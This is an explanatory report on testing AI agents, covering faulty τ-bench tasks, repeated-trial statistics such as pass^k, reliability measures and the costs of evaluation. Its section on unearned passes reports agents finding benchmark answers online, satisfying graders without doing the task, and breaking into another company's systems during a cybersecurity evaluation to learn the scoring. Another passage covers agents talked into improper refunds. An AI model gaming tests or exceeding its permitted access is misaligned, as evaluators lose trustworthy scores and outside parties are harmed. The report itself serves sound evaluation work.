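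Removing any set of tasks that agents fail will raise the average, so it matters that the faults are real. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that had low pass rates, but they describe a specific fault in each task they removed, such as a date of birth in the answer key that differs from the one in the database. A harder problem is that the judges examined only failed trials, as instructed, so this part of the audit could not detect tasks that agents can pass without completing them correctly. Some of the 25 tasks the team kept may have this fault, so the corrected 40.0% may be too high.

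### A second team finds most of the same faults

Six months earlier, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon had audited the same tasks in *SABER*. They reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and published a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this work only after finishing their own analysis, so comparing the two sets of findings is a useful test of how reliable such audits are.

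The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 airline tasks. If each had flagged half of the tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 25. The table below uses the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty as the reference:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Among the 25 judged faulty | Among the other 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

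The two models caught nearly all the faults but also flagged many tasks that the researchers considered sound. The overlap may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers checked the tasks by hand after the models had produced a list. But Sonnet flagged all 24 tasks that the Amazon team had flagged, and those included four of Sonnet's nine apparent false alarms. A tester can use a model to make a first list, but deleting every task on it would remove some that are hard but fair, which would inflate the score.

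Careful reviewers can still miss errors in a test. Three of the airline tasks require the agent to give a customer a certificate that the policy doesn't allow, and the Amazon team corrected only two of them.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that wrong answers in the test's answer key limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked details the agent needed. In one example, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one.

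The airline ceiling is approximate, because an agent can match a wrong answer by making the same mistake. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, continuously runs the airline tasks from the successor τ²-bench. OpenRouter's page *τ²-Bench: Airline* showed GPT-5.1 leading with 80.0% on November 20, 2026. Corrections to the tasks could also explain a score above 70%.

Some of the Amazon team's corrections accept results that the original grader wrongly rejected. For example, a customer who asks for the second-cheapest flight may now get either of two suitable itineraries. In four other tasks, the original answer was to leave the database unchanged, but the team concluded that the agent should cancel, change or book a flight. On those tasks, the original grader fails an agent that does the right thing and may pass one that does nothing.

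### Corrections can change which model looks best

The Amazon team ran three models from 2025 on both versions of the tasks. Each score is an average of three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

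GPT-5 scored lowest of the three models on the original airline tasks, although the six-point spread over 150 trials per model could easily be chance. It scored highest on the corrected tasks, 20 points ahead of Qwen. A company choosing by the original scores would probably have passed over the strongest model.

GPT-5's score rose by 33.6 points. If wrong answers had limited scores to 70%, correcting them could add at most about 30 points, so the clearer instructions probably helped as well. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-5 gained most. It may have followed the written policy more strictly than the other models, which would have lowered its score whenever the expected answer broke the policy. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also tied on the original airline tasks but scored about ten points apart on Anthropic's corrected version.

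### Removing tasks or repairing them

Princeton HAL removed the faulty airline tasks. Its page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the 26 tasks that remain, one more than Kirgis and colleagues kept, and its main results use this set. Removing tasks is quick and doesn't require anyone to decide what the right answer was. But it leaves a smaller test, which may no longer cover every kind of request. If every cancellation task were faulty, for instance, the clean set would contain no cancellations.

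Sierra made more than 75 task fixes in the third version of its benchmark, released in March 2026. The project's code page, *tau2 bench*, lists wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions, impossible conditions, and cases where the simulated user had no instructions for what to do if its request failed. Sierra credits many of the fixes to outside audits, especially Amazon's, and to contributions from users, including Anthropic. These faults had been in the benchmark since 2024, and companies had quoted its scores for most of that time.

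Scores from before and after a test is repaired can't be compared directly. If a company's agent scored 60% in January and a newer version scored 75% on the repaired test in March, the company can't tell whether the agent improved until it runs the January version on the repaired test.

### A large correction with two causes

On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, fixing faults in the test and using a less restrictive agent harness together raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%. One fault was easy to recognise in a transcript, because the grader had compared an agent's answer of 96.12 with the reference answer of 96.124991… and marked it wrong.

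Kirgis and colleagues attribute an underestimate of 17% to overly strict ranges for numerical answers. If they mean 17 of the 53 percentage points, the other 36 came from the new harness and the remaining repairs. A company that changes the harness and repairs the test should also run the old harness on the repaired test. Otherwise it can't tell how much of the gain comes from correcting the test and how much from a better agent, or fairly compare the 95% with other models' scores in the old harness.

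### Passes that an agent did not earn

In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed an agent from its τ-bench airline leaderboard. According to the page *TAU-bench Airline*, the agent's harness gave the model a file of worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. This leak affected every model that ran in the harness.

A tester can look for such leaks by searching the agent's prompts, examples and memory for names and reservation numbers from the tasks. The tester can also write new trips with different cities, dates and prices but similar difficulty. If the agent does much worse on the new trips, it may have seen the old ones. A program that generates tasks, like the one behind CRAB-Bench, makes this comparison easy to repeat.

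Agents can also obtain answers during a trial. Kirgis and colleagues collect published cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers on the web or satisfied a grader without doing the task. The final result looks correct in these cases, so a tester who reads only failures will miss them. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents broke into another company's systems, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Testers should keep the answers and the grading code where the agent can't reach them, and read some of the passes, especially unusually fast ones.

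### Would a better test make reading transcripts unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better test design can't replace reading transcripts, because as tasks get longer, even the most careful designers can't foresee every way an agent will complete or evade them. They accept in theory that testers should build better tests and skip the reading. This objection is reasonable, since reading transcripts takes time and most of the faults above were in the tasks and graders.

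Their own data partly support the objection. The Amazon team describes its audit as a review of the tasks, and the audit found 20 of the 25 faults. Two of the five it missed were conflicts between the answer and the policy, which a more careful review could have caught. The other three show up mainly when an agent runs. In one, the grader mishandled a data type and rejected correct actions. In the other two, the simulated user departed from its intended path, for example by cancelling a flight when it should have asked for a certificate. The comparison is imperfect because the Amazon team had also analysed transcripts for another part of its study.

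Transcripts can also show differences between agents that a sound test misses. On 13 of the 25 sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Kirgis and colleagues used a judge to find the trials in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. This difference matters to an airline because an agent that refuses too much annoys customers, while one that can be talked into refunds loses money. Once the airline knows about the problem, it can write more tasks with insistent customers and use an ordinary state check to measure how often the agent gives in.

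Better-built tests therefore reduce the need to read transcripts but don't eliminate it. Testers can turn each fault they find into an automatic check, so nobody has to find it again. But a new model may do something no earlier model did, as Opus 4.5 did when it found the loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic's staff regularly read transcripts to check whether failures seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why.

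A company with thousands of trials will need a language model to read some of the transcripts, and the model can make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing its labels with people's on transcripts that nobody used to write its instructions. How accurate the model must be depends on the question. If the company wants to find any trial in which the agent deleted another customer's booking, a missed case could be serious, but false alarms matter little because a person can check the few trials the model flags. If the company wants to know how often travellers talk the agent into exceeding the budget, missed cases and false alarms both distort the estimate.

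## How many runs are needed and what a score means

Even if the test itself has no errors, an agent can book the Chicago to Pittsburgh trip in one trial and fail in the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, one agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. An agent can have a steady average score even when it is unreliable on half of the tasks.

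### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation comes from the agent. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and one different question early in a conversation can change everything after it. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but runs can still differ when it is set to zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Even at temperature zero, the overall score had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists some causes of this remaining variation, including rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and changes in how many requests a server processes together.

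The simulated user varies too. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, in a test called Thinkingbox-bench. The simulated customer's first message was always the same, but a language model wrote the later ones, so their wording changed between trials.

The environment may time out or return an error. Li and colleagues count such system errors as failed trials, so a temporary problem at a model provider can lower an agent's score. An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same transcript. In *AgentLens*, though, most of the variance in the overall score came from whether the agent completed the task.

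Customers will experience a real booking system's errors and the agent's randomness, but inconsistency in the judge's grading affects only the test score. A tester should therefore grade some transcripts twice to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the judge, and reduce that share if it is large.

### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a program can often pick out the working attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed, for work such as customer service that needs consistency. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$ and the trials are independent,

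$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

At $p = 75\%$, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%.

The tester doesn't know $p$, so they run $n$ trials and count the successes, $c$. The unbiased estimates for one task are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ trials from $n$. Suppose the agent passes six of eight trials. Of the 56 ways to choose three trials, 20 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%. The tester repeats this for every task and averages the results.

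Cubing the observed success rate instead gives $0.75^3 = 42\%$, but this shortcut can count the same successful trial two or three times. If the true success rate is 75% and the tester repeats the eight trials many times, the cubed rates average 47%, while the unbiased estimates average the correct 42%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the shortcut is too high on average whenever $k$ is above 1 and success is neither certain nor impossible. The unbiased estimate is still rough for a single task, since five successes in eight trials give 18% and seven give 63%.

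Both estimates also assume that the trials are comparable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this requires earlier attempts to leave no changes behind for later ones.

### The same average with different repeatability

Two agents can both pass 75% of trials on average and still differ in how often they repeat a success:

| Agent | Success rate on each task | Average | pass^3 |
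|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 75% on every task | 75% | 42% |
| Uneven | 100% on half of the tasks, 50% on the other half | 75% | 56% |

The uneven agent's pass^3 is the average of $1^3$ and $0.5^3$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when the probability of success varies, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k.

Li and colleagues found a much larger contrast between two real models:

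| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 trials | Mixed results | Failed all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 tasks | 129 tasks | 147 tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 tasks | 408 tasks | 31 tasks |

With 20 trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks that the model passed every time, which is 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. The published figures are higher, at 46.9% and 17.6%, because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. They chose this biased method because the unbiased estimate of pass^k is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

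A model's consistency can vary with the kind of work. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 44% on a single trial to 13% when it had to pass a task in all eight trials (pass^8), and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 69% to 44%. If Opus had passed every audit task 69% of the time, its pass^8 would have been only 5%, so it must have passed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

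pass^k describes repeated attempts at the *same* request. If a traveller books three different trips that resemble random tasks from the test, the chance that all three succeed is 42% with either the even or the uneven agent. pass^k also assumes sound tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty ones had nearly halved the average pass^5 on τ-bench's airline tasks.

### The uncertainty of one score

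Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks once each and passes about 75%. If the tasks are a random sample of the requests that matter, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50}} = 6.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, on either side, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%.

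Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have large effects. With 50 separate tasks per version, a tester can reliably detect an improvement of about 25 points. That may be enough for a first prototype, but the effects of most later changes are too small to detect reliably with so few tasks.

The formula is unreliable when an agent passes every trial. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a margin of error of zero, but an agent that succeeds only 86% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 20.

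The ordinary standard error also assumes that the tasks are independent. If a company writes tasks for 20 trips and makes ten slight variations of each, the 200 tasks aren't independent, because an agent that mishandles one variation will probably mishandle the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for the similarity within each group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

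### Telling two agents apart

A company may want to know whether a new version that scores 80% is really better than an old one that scores 75%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each version attempts its own random set of tasks once, the number of tasks each needs is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.20}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

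The company needs fewer tasks if both versions attempt the same ones. Otherwise, one version may do better because it happened to get easier trips. When the tasks are shared, only those on which the versions get different results affect the comparison. Suppose that only the new version passes on 10% of all tasks, and only the old one passes on another 5%. The top of the fraction becomes $0.15 - 0.05^2$, and the company needs only about 460 tasks. If the results were uncorrelated, the versions would disagree on 35% of tasks, and sharing tasks would not reduce the number needed. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models, so testers should give both versions the same tasks whenever they can.

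Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox's 104 booking tasks before and after extra training. Its success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two scores came from separate tasks, the gain would be 9.3 ± 9.4 points, a range that includes zero. But both scores come from the same tasks, and the reported standard error of the gain is only 1.1 points, which narrows the range to 9.3 ± 2.2 points.

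Pairing alone doesn't explain why that interval is so narrow. Random variation among the 20 trials of each task would by itself produce a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the published figure appears to omit how much the gain varies from task to task. The result is good evidence that training helped on these 104 tasks, but the interval for new booking tasks should be wider.

Agents with similar overall scores can also differ on the tasks that matter to a buyer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were nearly tied across all of Thinkingbox, at 66.5% and 65.4%. On the booking tasks, Opus passed 50.0% and GPT-5.4 passed 68.1%, a gap more than three times its standard error.

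### More trials or more tasks

Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true success rate across tasks and $\sigma^2$ the average variance between trials of one task. With $n$ tasks and $K$ trials of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K}{n}$$

More trials shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both. For the uneven agent, the 95% intervals are:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | 95% interval |
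|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±12.0 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | ±8.2 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | ±7.3 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | ±5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.7 points |

Even unlimited trials of the same 50 tasks would leave an interval of ±6.9 points, because a different set of 50 tasks might be easier or harder.

A common mistake is to treat repeated trials of the same task as if each were a new task. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3 points.

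More trials do help when the company cares about those exact tasks, such as a fixed set that every release must pass. The first term then drops out, and running five trials per task instead of one narrows the uneven agent's interval from ±9.8 to ±4.4 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of its 500 tasks, and a 1-point gain about 36. These numbers match a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so they appear to account for random variation on the same 500 tasks but not for the choice of tasks.

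Repeated trials are also the only way to estimate pass^k for k above 1 and to find tasks that the agent passes only some of the time. Since extra trials cost money, a reasonable plan for a travel agent is to run three to five trials per task and spend the rest of the budget on new trips. A company that needs pass^8 has to run at least eight trials per task.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between tasks. The test should use the same temperature as the product.

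### Measuring reliability separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a success rate leaves out much of what people mean by a reliable agent. They borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them in twelve ways:

| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and consume similar amounts of time and money |
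| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

To measure outcome consistency, the paper takes the success rate $\hat p_t$ on each task $t$ and averages $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. With enough trials, the even agent would score 0.25 and the uneven agent 0.50. With the paper's five runs per task, chance raises these scores. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would average 0.20 instead of 0.

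High consistency can mean that an agent fails every time. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 13 agents, and the one with the lowest success rate, 21.3%, has the highest outcome consistency, 0.72.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file work. The researchers also rephrased each request in five ways, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. GPT-4o judged the safety violations.

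Success rates rose steadily across these releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Confidence ratings became more accurate and rule violations became rarer, but outcome consistency remained low. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

How far reliability lagged depends partly on the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models already recovered well from failed tools and changed formats, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. Predictability can improve simply because the agent succeeds more often. The researchers measure it with a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always reports its true average success rate scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%, even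 though it can't tell which tasks will fail in either case. The finding that outcomes remained inconsistent is easier to interpret than the trend in the overall score. With only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models on τ-bench could also be due to chance.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score and recommend treating it as a separate hard limit, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

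### Choosing a measure for the product

The right measure depends on how many attempts the agent gets and who checks its work:

| Product | Main measure |
|---|---|
| An agent that gets one attempt to book a trip | Average success rate (pass@1), with a separate limit on harmful failures |
| A planner that proposes several trips, one of which the traveller or a program can select | pass@k |
| An agent that must decide identical refund requests the same way | Outcome consistency, alongside correctness |
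| An agent that repeats the same booking every week | pass^k |
| An agent that passes difficult requests to staff | How well its confidence separates successes from failures |

Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents whose customers need consistency, but pass@1 is the relevant score for a traveller who makes one request and gets one attempt. Pass@3 gives credit for success on a later attempt, which doesn't help her if the agent has already bought the wrong ticket. Pass^3 also depends on two further attempts that won't happen in her case.

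pass^k can still be useful to the company that sells the booking agent. The even and uneven agents serve the same share of travellers, but the uneven agent's failures all fall on half of the tasks. If those tasks have something recognisable in common, such as flexible dates, the company can send such requests to staff and let the agent book the rest. With the even agent, there is no group of requests that it can safely automate.

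The company should use success rates from repeated trials of each kind of request to decide what to automate, rather than rely on the agent to identify the difficult requests. In the τ-bench experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to do so.

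## What it costs to build, run and maintain

A company that tests its AI travel agent pays people to write and check the tasks, and engineers to build the databases or copied websites that the agent will act on. Most of that spending comes at the start. With every release, the company also pays to run the trials and to repair the test, for as long as it uses the test. Each trial uses a language model for the agent, and often two more for the simulated user and the judge.

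### The price of tasks and copied sites

The best-known prices are for tasks and environments that AI companies buy mainly for reinforcement learning rather than evaluation. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and software reinforces whatever led to success. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2026. An employee of one supplier estimated that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

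Several interviewees agreed that a task costs $200 to $2,000. The highest figure, $20,000, was rare and applied to especially complex software engineering. The usual figure for a copied website, about $20,000, comes from Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They describe suppliers that hire overseas developers to rebuild sites such as DoorDash, and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, according to a single interviewee.

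These prices are only a rough guide to what a tester would pay. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones, and a tester has good reason to want one, because the model inside the travel agent may have trained on the tasks if the supplier also sells them to an AI company. High prices also don't guarantee quality. One researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that many copied sites are hastily generated and too buggy to be useful.

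Writing tasks in-house can be cheaper. Six annotators wrote Pham-Dinh and colleagues' 369 tasks in three months. If each annotator worked eight hours a week, a task took about 1.7 hours, or $170 at $100 an hour. That is slightly below the bottom of the market range, but it excludes the researchers' own time.

### What one trial costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an average of $1.84 each. They ran nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, on nine benchmarks. A full run of the cheapest benchmark, which tests scientific data analysis, cost $13 on average, while a run of Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, cost more than $450. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected the model's run of 300 tasks to cost about $20,000.

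Customer-service tests are among the cheaper ones to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's cost records and found that the median run of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks cost $22, or $0.44 per task. The most expensive run cost $180.

Browser agents cost more because they have to read page after page. The table shows what several of them cost on WebArena-Pro, which uses copied sites, and on ClawBench, which uses live ones:

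| Test | Model and harness | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Pro | GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 62.3% | $0.55 | $0.89 |
| WebArena-Pro | Kimi 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 60.7% | $1.13 | $1.87 |
| WebArena-Pro | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 62.3% | $1.29 | $2.07 |
| WebArena-Pro | Claude Opus 4.7, GenericAgent | 25.3% | $2.67 | $10.54 |
| ClawBench | GLM-5, OpenClaw | 24.2% | $0.64 | $2.64 |
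| ClawBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 33.3% | $7.51 | $22.53 |

One pass over ClawBench's 153 tasks with Sonnet costs about $1,150, or $7.51 per task, and five passes would cost about $5,750. Zhang and colleagues say the expense limited how many repeated trials they could report. Failed trials are often more expensive than successful ones. Sonnet made a median of 64 tool calls in successful trials and 120 in failed ones, many of them repeated attempts to get past a bot check.

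The judge, by contrast, can cost very little. Kerboua and colleagues graded all 300 WebArena-Pro tasks with a small open-weight model for less than $4, or about 1.3 cents per trial. Their figures include retries but not the cost of hosting the sites.

### Why similar agents can differ so much in price

The $22,000 experiment in *General Agent Evaluation* combined five agents with three models on six benchmarks. The most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an analysis from the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation, cites this gap as evidence that the agent harness is a major driver of cost. But the experiment also varied the model, so differences in model prices may account for part of the gap.

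A comparison by Kapoor and colleagues on Online Mind2Web also changed both the harness and the model. One harness with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored two percentage points higher. The ninefold cost gap can't be attributed to either the harness or the model. Model prices alone can differ by more than that; in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for the same amount of input text.

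Paying for a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues. Even so, a company can't switch to a cheaper agent just for the test, because it needs to test the configuration its customers will use. The cost of a trial is therefore also a first estimate of the cost of serving a customer.

### Upkeep

Published accounts rarely report the cost of maintenance, which consists largely of dealing with small interruptions. While Kapoor and colleagues were running their tests, OpenAI removed one setting from the interface of two models, and several agent harnesses stopped working. Some providers also replaced the model behind a name without notice, so an agent's score could change even though its developers had changed nothing. The leaked examples in the τ-bench airline harness were discovered only after the team had paid for the trials.

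Before the team built a shared evaluation harness, connecting one benchmark to a new set of agents could take a person a week. Afterwards, it could take only hours. A company with a single test and a single agent would gain less from building a shared harness.

Copying websites and keeping the copies current takes extra work. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to copy real websites automatically, but did not measure how much effort the updates take. Tasks also need repairs, as τ-bench's did.

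### A budget for the travel test

Suppose the company wants 150 trips like the one from Chicago to Pittsburgh, three copied travel sites and five trials per task. Each release then needs 750 trials. The agent costs $1.84 per trial, the leaderboard's average, and the judge costs about $0.01, as on WebArena-Pro. The simulated user's $0.20 is an assumption. One release costs

$$150 \times 5 \times (1.84 + 0.20 + 0.01) \approx 1{,}540 \text{ dollars}$$

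The company can buy the tasks and sites or make them itself. If it buys them, the budget assumes $1,000 per task and $20,000 per site. If it makes them, the budget assumes two hours of work per task and one week per site to check what a coding agent built, all at $100 an hour. In both cases, the budget also assumes two working days of upkeep per release.

| Item | Bought: first release | Bought: after 20 releases | In-house: first release | In-house: after 20 releases |
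|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $150,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Copied sites | $60,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Trials | $1,540 | $30,800 | $1,540 | $30,800 |
| Upkeep | $1,600 | $32,000 | $1,600 | $32,000 |
| Total | $213,140 | $272,800 | $45,140 | $104,800 |

Tasks are the largest expense at the first release, whether the company buys everything or does the work in-house. If it buys everything, they are still the largest after twenty releases. If it does the work in-house, upkeep, trials and tasks cost about the same by then, and small changes to the assumptions would change their order.

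The assumptions that matter most are the price of a bought task and the agent's cost per trial. If bought tasks cost less than $400 each, the three sites become the largest initial cost. If the agent costs as much per trial as Sonnet did on ClawBench, trials for twenty releases cost about $116,000, far more than anything else in the in-house budget.

The table is also based on only one run of the test per release, but developers usually want to test many changes along the way. With ten full runs per release, trials cost $308,000 over twenty releases, more than everything else combined in either version. A company that expects to test this often should focus on making each run cheaper, even though almost all of the first invoice will be for tasks and sites.

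### Are outcome evaluations the most expensive kind?

Outcome evaluations have a reputation for being the costliest way to test a model. The figures that the EvalEval Coalition collected don't support this as a general rule:

| Test | What it involves | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | Serving simulated airline customers | $0.31 to $180 |
| GAIA | Answering questions with web research and files | $7.80 to $2,829 |
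| HELM (2022) | Answering questions in 42 settings, with no agent | $85 to $10,926 |
| RE-Bench | Doing AI research that includes training models | $140 to $840 |
| The Well | Training a new type of model on 16 scientific datasets | About $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | Training models for 75 data-science competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

An airline test can cost less than a large set of questions. The Well is expensive because scoring each new model design requires 80 training runs of 12 hours on a high-end processor.

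PaperBench and MLE-Bench are both outcome evaluations, and they cost so much because their tasks require long computations. Grading can also be expensive when the result is a large body of code. In PaperBench, the agent's work costs about $8,000, and the usual judge adds $1,320. With OpenAI's o1, a more expensive model, as the judge, grading would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the agent's work.

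Expert grading can cost even more. OpenAI's GDPval has over 1,000 tasks, such as preparing a tax return or slides for a client, drawn from 44 occupations. According to Kourabi and Patel, experts compare each result with a human professional's work and choose the better one. If each comparison took half an hour at $100 an hour, grading 1,000 results once would cost $50,000. A booking test avoids this expense because a program can check the database for the reservation almost for free.

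Outcome evaluation is expensive compared with running the same model on a typical set of questions. The agent works through many steps on each task, and testers who care about consistency have to pay for repeated trials. The EvalEval Coalition calculates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

### Why agent tests are harder to shrink

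Researchers have found that they can often drop most of the questions in a benchmark. They could evaluate models on HELM with 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank them nearly the same. A related method reduced MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

The savings are much smaller for agent tests. Ndzomga proposes running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

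The benchmarks' starting size explains much of the difference. If a tester cut τ-bench's 50 airline tasks by a factor of 140, as in the MMLU example, less than one task would remain. The EvalEval Coalition adds that each agent task is a long, variable process. Removing tasks doesn't shorten the ones that remain, and the tester may still have to run each one several times.

### What each way of saving gives up

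| Method | What it saves | What the tester may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Generate tasks and sites | Building | Working functions and realistic requests |
| Infer the back end with a language model | Building | An exact final state, and money on each trial |
| Use a cheaper simulated user | Running | A customer who follows instructions |
| Run only some tasks | Running | An accurate score, or coverage of some requests |
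| Stop trials early | Running | The outcome itself |

Generating tasks automatically can make them very cheap. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,040 test environments for $80 in model calls, about 8 cents each. *Tev* (2026) generates environments with programs that coding agents write once and people review. A new environment then takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time and doesn't require a language model.

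Xie and colleagues' copied websites cost an average of $2.63 each in recorded model calls. The full cost is higher because this figure omits some calls and the cost of running browsers. Of the 85 sites in their construction records, 59 passed, 15 failed because the original site blocked access, 6 failed for other reasons, and 5 had no report. On five sites that another team had copied with human help, the automatic copies looked more like the originals but passed 19 of 30 functional tests, while the other team's copies passed 23. A coding agent's own checks also missed faults. They passed in 219 of 229 recorded cases, but a separate verifier found well-supported discrepancies in 39.

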